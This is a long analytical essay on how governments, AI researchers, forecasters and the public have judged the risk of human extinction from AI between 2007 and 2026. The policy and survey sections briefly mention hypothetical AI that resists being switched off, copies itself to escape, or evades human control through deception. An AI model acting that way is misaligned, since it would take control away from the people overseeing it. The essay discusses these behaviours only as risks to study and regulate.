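The committee's main argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety would build the ability to handle larger ones later. This argument would apply however distant or unlikely the feared outcomes were.

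The logic is easy to set out. If p is the probability that the fears are justified, the value of a policy is

p × (its value if they are justified) + (1 − p) × (its value if they are not)

A policy that beats its rivals in both cases has the highest total for every value of p, so the government can choose it without settling the argument about probability. This reasoning requires that such a policy exist. It fails if some measure, such as a legal limit on building very capable systems, is worthwhile only when the danger is real and would take so long to prepare that work must start early. The committee did not examine such measures. It did recommend investing in long-term research, and it wanted officials to monitor AI milestones and report on them regularly to senior leaders, which is a sensible precaution if the reason for waiting is that the technology is far away.

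President Barack Obama took a similar line that month in an interview with *Wired* magazine. He told his national security staff not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile groups using specialised AI to break into important systems. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, also took part in the interview. He said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which the government could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. The IEEE Spectrum article rejects switching the machine off as a solution, because a superintelligent system would have foreseen it. Vinge had made the same objection to confinement in 1993.

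A month earlier, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Horvitz had set up as a successor to his AAAI panel, had reached a similar view. Its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, a conclusion mainly about the near term.

### The British reports, 2016 to 2021

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* on the same day as the White House report. The MPs focused mainly on whether people could understand a machine's decisions, and on bias, privacy and accountability. They thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector but vital to begin scrutiny at once. They asked for a standing commission on AI to examine the social, ethical and legal effects of recent and potential developments. The report made no recommendation specifically about superintelligence,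 although a commission with that remit could have studied it. The government did not create the commission in that form, but announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the following year.

A House of Lords committee was blunter in *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (2018). It wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The peers had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were more mundane, though still pressing. They complained that popular culture had taught people to picture AI as a humanoid robot, whether murderous or not. They objected mostly to the quality of the public conversation, and did not estimate how large the risk was or when it might arrive. Even so, one of the five principles they proposed was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt,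 destroy or deceive human beings.

Three years later the British government changed its position. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. Ministers acknowledged that AGI might sound like science fiction, but noted that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. Their first priority remained existing systems, but they promised to work with defence and national security officials and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

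The strategy marked a change in how the government read the experts, though it gave no probability and did not predict an early date. The Lords had grouped fear of superintelligence with the exaggerations of popular culture, while the strategy treated it as a view that respectable researchers held. Ministers had no policy for addressing this concern and used that as a reason to commission work.

### Which reason officials gave

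| Document | Unlikely? | Distant? | No policy to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Economic Committee, 2007 | Arrival plausible, serious harm unlikely | Not a main reason | Yes, short of giving up the benefits |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Yes, without a figure | Implied by slow progress | No, more research would help |
| White House, 2016 | Called speculative, not ruled out | Yes, at least decades | The same near-term policies suit either case |
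| House of Lords, 2018 | Fears out of proportion | Implied | Not discussed as a reason |
| UK government, 2021 | No | Existing systems come first | Not yet, so assess the risk |

The AI researchers were more willing than the officials to call the danger improbable. The officials relied more on the arguments that it was far off or that it made no difference to what they should do now. A higher probability estimate from an expert would have done little to change those conclusions unless the expert also expected the danger sooner or proposed a measure that governments could adopt.

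In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum distinguished scepticism about whether anyone will build superintelligence, whether it would be catastrophic and whether it deserves attention now. Baum thought most of this scepticism was honest intellectual disagreement, but he worried that AI companies might exploit it. Tobacco companies had defended their profits for decades by stressing scientific uncertainty about smoking, and he thought AI companies could acquire a similar motive if governments moved to regulate them. Their task would be easier, because the uncertainty about superintelligence is real and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

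His paper is a forecast based on analogy, and he offered little evidence that companies were already doing this. The analogy is also limited, because researchers had counted the deaths by the time tobacco companies were manufacturing doubt, whereas in 2018 nobody could show that the sceptics about superintelligence were wrong. A company's interest in an argument is a reason for legislators to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is true. Advocates of caution had interests too, since organisations that study a danger raise money by describing it.

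US law began to require estimates of catastrophic risk in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. The assessment must cover threats from emerging technologies as well as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and estimate separately how likely such events are and how much harm they would do.

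## The extinction warnings of 2023 and how governments answered

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. People who thought AI might end civilisation suddenly had a large audience, and over the next eight months presidents, prime ministers and senators had to answer them in public. None of the year's three best-known warnings gave a numerical probability. Of the leaders who responded, only the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said much about how likely the danger was.

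### A six-month pause or a permanent ban

The first warning was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and made public a week later. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every major developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The laboratories would spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

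The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its closest passage is a question about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which appears beside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers instead of estimating a probability. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable, and that new rules should make those systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A 5% chance of disaster leaves a reasonable doubt, as a 50% chance does, so the difference between them hardly matters under that standard, but the difference between 5% and one in a million matters a great deal. The signatories cited human cloning and eugenics as technologies that society had already stopped, though companies had far less money at stake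 in those.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die, and that he did not mean "some remote chance". He argued that people normally learn from a failed first attempt, but here nobody would be left to try again. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary, and for nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

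Whether a demand like that is justified depends heavily on the probability of extinction. Suppose that enforcing the ban raised the chance of nuclear war by ten percentage points, and that such a war would kill a quarter of humanity. The expected death toll would be 2.5% of everyone alive, so the ban would save more lives than it took only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% would have to reject it even if it worked perfectly, while someone who thought extinction nearly certain would consider the expected deaths small by comparison. A six-month pause would do much less harm, so people with very different estimates could support it.

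No major laboratory paused. Leaders at OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and Google rejected the idea, according to *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was setting up his own AI company at the time. The proposed six months ended in September, and the laboratories went on to train far more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute went further in 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter.

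### The White House briefing of 30 March

Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, raised both warnings at the White House the day after Yudkowsky's article appeared. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that a "comprehensive process" was under way and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles the administration had published the previous October.

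Doocy then mentioned an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and told him that his delivery was "quite something". He said the claim sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She again referred to the comprehensive process, and a minute later she thanked him for the drama and took the next question.

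David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, wrote in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) that the press secretary could not suppress her laughter when asked whether such a worry was crazy, and that unfortunately it was not. The transcript allows a kinder reading, since Doocy had phrased the question as a joke and Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". But she did not discuss the claim or give any of the reasons that earlier officials had offered for setting the danger aside.

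At the briefing on 4 April, the White House announced that President Joe Biden would discuss AI's risks and opportunities with his science advisers that day. When reporters asked him whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen, but it could be.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

In early May Vice President Kamala Harris summoned the heads of the leading AI companies and told them they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products (PBS, *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*). Less than two weeks later one of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

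The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read Altman a sentence Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a viewer's notes, records that Altman did not correct the misunderstanding and talked about employment, saying he expected jobs to get better.

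Marcus later pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and urged the senators to find out what it was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction. A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) called this answer vaguer and more frightening than Blumenthal's nightmare, and observed that the senators seemed to accept Altman's optimism about jobs.

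It is understandable that a senator would make that substitution, because unemployment was already a policy problem in Kingdon's sense. It had monthly statistics, committees responsible for it and voters who had lived through it, while extinction had none of these. Altman also had reasons not to press the point, since he was asking Congress to trust his company with the technology.

The hearing covered extinction as well as jobs. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might, deliberately or not, "kill all of us", and to say what rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, with safety tests that would include checking whether a model could copy itself and escape. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. They could support one without deciding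 whether it should mainly protect jobs or prevent extinction.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a warning about the risk that the senators had avoided addressing directly. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority "alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

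Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people working in AI had signed by the day of publication. They included Altman and the heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not, and neither did any other leader at his employer, Meta. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had co-chaired the sceptical AI researchers' panel of 2009.

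Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies, and that a list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. The same reasoning explains why the statement gave no probability, since any figure would have driven away people who thought it too high or too low. The drawback was that nobody could tell from a signature what the signatory believed.

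Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the statement, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had signed because he put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and resolved to stop signing group statements.

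Besides recording agreement, the Center for AI Safety wanted the statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned about the most severe risks. The preamble says that voicing such concern can be difficult. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky had cited in 2006, most people failed to report the smoke when their companions stayed calm. The statement was an attempt to show worried researchers that their colleagues were worried too. Krueger, who initiated the statement, later told Canadian MPs that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it.

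### Why pandemics and nuclear war

The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war placed AI among risks that governments already prepare for, even though none is likely to cause a disaster in a given year. Health ministries stockpile vaccines and track new viruses, and inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Legislatures fund this work without requiring an agreed probability of disaster, which suggested that they could do the same for AI.

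The word "alongside" left open how likely extinction from AI was compared with the other risks. The wording was compatible both with Toby Ord's estimates, which make AI about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and with Schneier's view that AI would not cause extinction at all. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signatories had not endorsed. In the release, Hendrycks argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

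The analogy is weakest on what to do. Nuclear inspectors know to look for uranium and plutonium, and health officials know roughly what a new influenza strain looks like, but nobody had agreed on what an AI inspector should count. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The most obvious thing for such a body to track is the specialised chips used to train AI. Krueger made that case to the Canadian MPs, pointing out that very few companies can produce them.

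Bengio did not think experts had to agree on the probability of extinction before taking the risk seriously. He argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that extinction would be so catastrophic that such risks need special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". This is a good argument for research, which might show that the risk is negligible, but a weaker one for costly restrictions, which would be a waste if the risk is negligible.

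### The White House is asked again

On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the new warning seriously. The White House transcript records no laughter this time. Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril, mentioned the recent meeting with company heads, and ended by saying, "we're taking this extremely seriously."

His words differ less from Jean-Pierre's than the change in mood suggests. She had said "very seriously" in March. Neither of them announced a new policy or said whether AI could cause human extinction or how likely that was. In March the warning had come from one researcher at a small institute, and in May it came from executives who had been in the White House that month. The questioners were also different, and the second was not joking, so two exchanges can't show how much the signatories' standing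 mattered. No new estimate of the probability of extinction had appeared between March and May.

The next day, Biden told air force officers at their graduation ceremony that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were very worried AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", according to the Washington Examiner (2023). In Britain, Sunak said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was looking carefully at the reports.

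### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Many researchers who study AI's current harms, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, thought the warnings made their work harder. The first reference in the pause letter was a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They replied on 31 March that the harms worth regulating were already happening and came from companies' choices, not from imaginary digital minds. When the extinction statement appeared, Bender called its list of signatories a "wall of shame", according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023).

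Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest version of the objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the statement. They accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity and that recent progress had perhaps made this more likely. But they denied that preventing this was a global priority, because a priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off, governments should first deal with harms they could already reduce.

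They also argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI would probably be able to do anything a rogue AI might do, and sooner. They added that the executives who had signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules these executives proposed would strengthen their position. For example, a licence that a large company can easily afford may keep a small competitor out.

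Hendrycks replied in the report carried by KSL that society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of today's products while also preparing for catastrophes. He said nobody was claiming that ChatGPT could end the world, and compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who gave warnings in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb.

Hendrycks's answer meets the argument about urgency reasonably well, because a danger ten years away is urgent now if preparation takes ten years. Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off, but Hinton had said that month that he no longer believed it was decades away. Hendrycks had less to say about power, and the executives' commercial interests are a good reason to be careful about letting their companies write the rules.

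Researchers later ran experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 some campaigners tried to combine the two concerns. That October the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

### Promises, hearings and an executive order

On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They promised to let outside experts test new models before release, to protect the models from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and whether a model could copy itself. The promises applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already released. The pause letter had called for a halt to building models above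 a similar threshold, but the companies agreed to test them instead.

Blumenthal held another hearing four days later, with Bengio, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as witnesses. This time he did not turn the subject to jobs. He said in his opening speech, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". According to *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing*, he wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". His examples were an AI that resists being switched off and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He gave no probability for either. In September he and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, proposed a licensing system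 run by an independent body.

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the pause letter's threshold, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order's threshold was about five times higher. The models of concern included any that might help amateurs make biological weapons or that might evade human control through deception. The order also had long passages on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which is some evidence that officials could attend to present and future harms together. It did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

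### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Sunak invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement. He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", if they materialised, the consequences would be incredibly serious.

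The signatories had not said how likely extinction was, so "unlikely" was Sunak's own addition. His government's science office had just taken a similar position in a paper, which found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but reported that many experts considered one very unlikely. Like the AI researchers' panel of 2009, Sunak called extreme outcomes unlikely in order to calm the public, but he argued for spending public money anyway, reasoning from expected loss without calculating it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. It grew out of a taskforce to which his government had already committed £100 million. He did not propose a law, saying that Britain would not rush to regulate because it was hard to write sensible rules for something nobody yet fully understood.

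The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or accidental loss of control. They did not mention extinction or estimate how likely a catastrophe was, so diplomats who disagreed about the probability could all accept the wording. Researchers had likewise accepted a statement in May that gave no probability and called for making extinction risk a priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

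In a speech in London the same day, Harris came close to the ethics researchers' position. She acknowledged that AI might help people make weapons that endanger millions, then asked whether losing his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not also "existential" for an elderly man. She also announced an American safety institute.

### What lasted and what governments refused

| Measure of 2023 | Binding? | What became of it |
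|---|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary commitments | No | Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and 16 made further safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 |
| US executive order | Yes, a duty to report | President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Further summits followed, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in 2025 |
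| British AI Safety Institute | No power to block a release | The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stressed crime and national security |
| US AI Safety Institute | No power to block a release | The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio. The report has lasted longer than most other initiatives from 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026.

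No government imposed the moratorium that the pause letter had asked for. Congress created neither the licensing agency that Altman had proposed nor the independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, and no treaty set up an inspectorate like the nuclear one. The European Union went furthest. In December 2023 its negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties took effect in August 2025, but companies there still do not need a licence to train a model. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk of extinction, and asked them to make this Canada's first foreign policy priority.

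## Expert and public estimates compared, 2012 to 2026

The best-known AI warnings of 2023 gave no probabilities, but researchers had been asking AI specialists for them since 2012, and pollsters later put similar questions to the public. The two groups' answers are hard to compare because both depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a large American poll in 2023, people who had to give a percentage put the chance of extinction from AI about three times as high as AI researchers did. But when pollsters ask an open-ended question about what might end humanity, most people don't mention AI.

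### What AI researchers answer

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a small but much-cited early survey, a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years of AI reaching roughly human level, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure includes outcomes far short of an existential catastrophe, so it is not a p(doom). Some of the experts had attended AGI conferences, where people probably took the idea more seriously than the rest of the field did.

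A decade later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported the largest survey of the field up to that time. The survey went to researchers who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded in autumn 2023. Three randomly chosen groups each saw a different question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the table, the median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, and the mean is the average.

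| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control of AI. These estimates are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Somebody might also use a controllable system to do it, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. A smaller survey in 2022 found the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to believe in.

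Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimates of the probability of extinction did not change. These results are compatible because neither of the extinction questions asked in both years had a deadline, so a researcher could expect AI much sooner without thinking it any more dangerous.

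The dates also depend on the wording. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines, and their answers put the milestone 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which put it 34 years away. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues take these effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to the future, though they still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess.

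In a separate question, respondents assumed that somebody would build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that the machines will exist should, if anything, raise the estimate, but respondents may have given extinction less here because they also had to assign probability to several other outcomes. More than two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%.

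Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This result is uncertain because 85% of researchers didn't answer the survey, and nobody knows how much their views differ from those of the respondents. In the extreme case where all of them would have given less than 10%, the true share would be 6% to 8%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

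Self-selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked nearly the same question of people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median.

The best-known individuals disagree even more widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests this is partly because many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues likewise found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. This may be because the arguments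 persuade people who study them, or because people who are already afraid of AI spend more time reading about it. Surveys taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Specialists against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of predicting events, while superforecasters have been unusually accurate, at least on short-range questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought the two kinds of expertise together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone and then in groups, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

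| Human extinction caused by AI | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the specialists put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

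A difference this large could change policy. The economist Charles Jones's baseline calculation justifies no spending if the risk is below about 0.25%. His model covers a shorter period than the forecasts to 2050, but the superforecasters' 0.03% is far below his cut-off and the AI experts' 1.1% is far above it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Estimates also varied enormously within each group. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts' answers ranged from one in a thousand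 to near certainty.

The participants had also seen earlier estimates. Their briefing on AI listed seven, and four of these were exactly 5%. People tend to adjust from a number they have just seen, so the earlier surveys may have influenced the experts' 3%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

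The specialists therefore understood AI progress better, though neither group understood it well. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

The superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, but speed mainly affects the chance that AGI arrives, and the tournament's figures suggest that this explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimate and the AI experts'. The median superforecaster gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. If all of the group's 0.03% extinction estimate came from AGI, complete certainty about its arrival would raise the estimate fivefold, to about 0.15%, still only a seventh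 of the AI experts' 1.1%. The rest of the disagreement must concern how dangerous AGI would be, which AI results in mathematics contests cannot settle. The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the checked questions and their views of long-term risk.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and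 another for rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These median expert answers partly separate the two probabilities that a single p(doom) combines. If an expert who gave these answers thought slow and rapid progress equally likely and ignored everything in between, their overall figure for 2100 would be 6%. If they then learned that progress would be rapid, the figure would rise to 10% without any new evidence about safety. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a much larger one could occur.

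Panellists also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Although superforecasters showed little concern in 2022, they evidently consider accidents and attacks on this scale likely.

In late 2025, another group of researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts see how the whole group answered and can then revise their own ratings. *New paper*, an online summary of the study, reports that the experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from 18 of the 24 risks within five years. The other panel's estimate of 1% or less by 2030 is not directly comparable, because its threshold was more than 800 million deaths, whereas one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses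 counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, after a reader noticed a mistake in how one result was framed. The institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but had presented their answers as ordinary probabilities.

### The public's estimates

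The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019 through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. Each respondent considered five global risks picked at random from a list of 15. The questionnaire, in GovAI's *Appendix B*, describes the AI risk as "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment" within ten years, so the survey did not measure fear of extinction.

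The public's mean estimate of the chance of widespread harm from AI was 45%. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that this tied with synthetic biology as the lowest of the 15 dangers. AI also ranked second from last for the size of its impact, just above a failure to address climate change. The same public gave 69% to major natural disasters, 68% to large cyberattacks and 49% to the use of weapons of mass destruction. Because people gave high numbers to every danger, their ranking of the dangers is more informative than the numbers themselves. The answer scale also pushed low estimates up, because somebody who thought the risk was one in a million could only choose "less than 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5%.

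Five years later, in April 2023, with the pause letter in the news, Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to the effective altruism movement, asked 2,444 American adults directly about human extinction (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Asked to pick the most likely cause from a short list, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, which ranked below asteroids. About 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty years.

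A YouGov poll at about the same time seemed to show much more fear, with 44% of respondents calling extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Its answer options also differed, and people may choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 Americans to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would have answered exactly zero.

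In the same poll, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Half of the public put the risk at 15% or less, so at least some of those who agreed must have thought extinction fairly unlikely. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who endorse such a statement may not endorse any particular policy.

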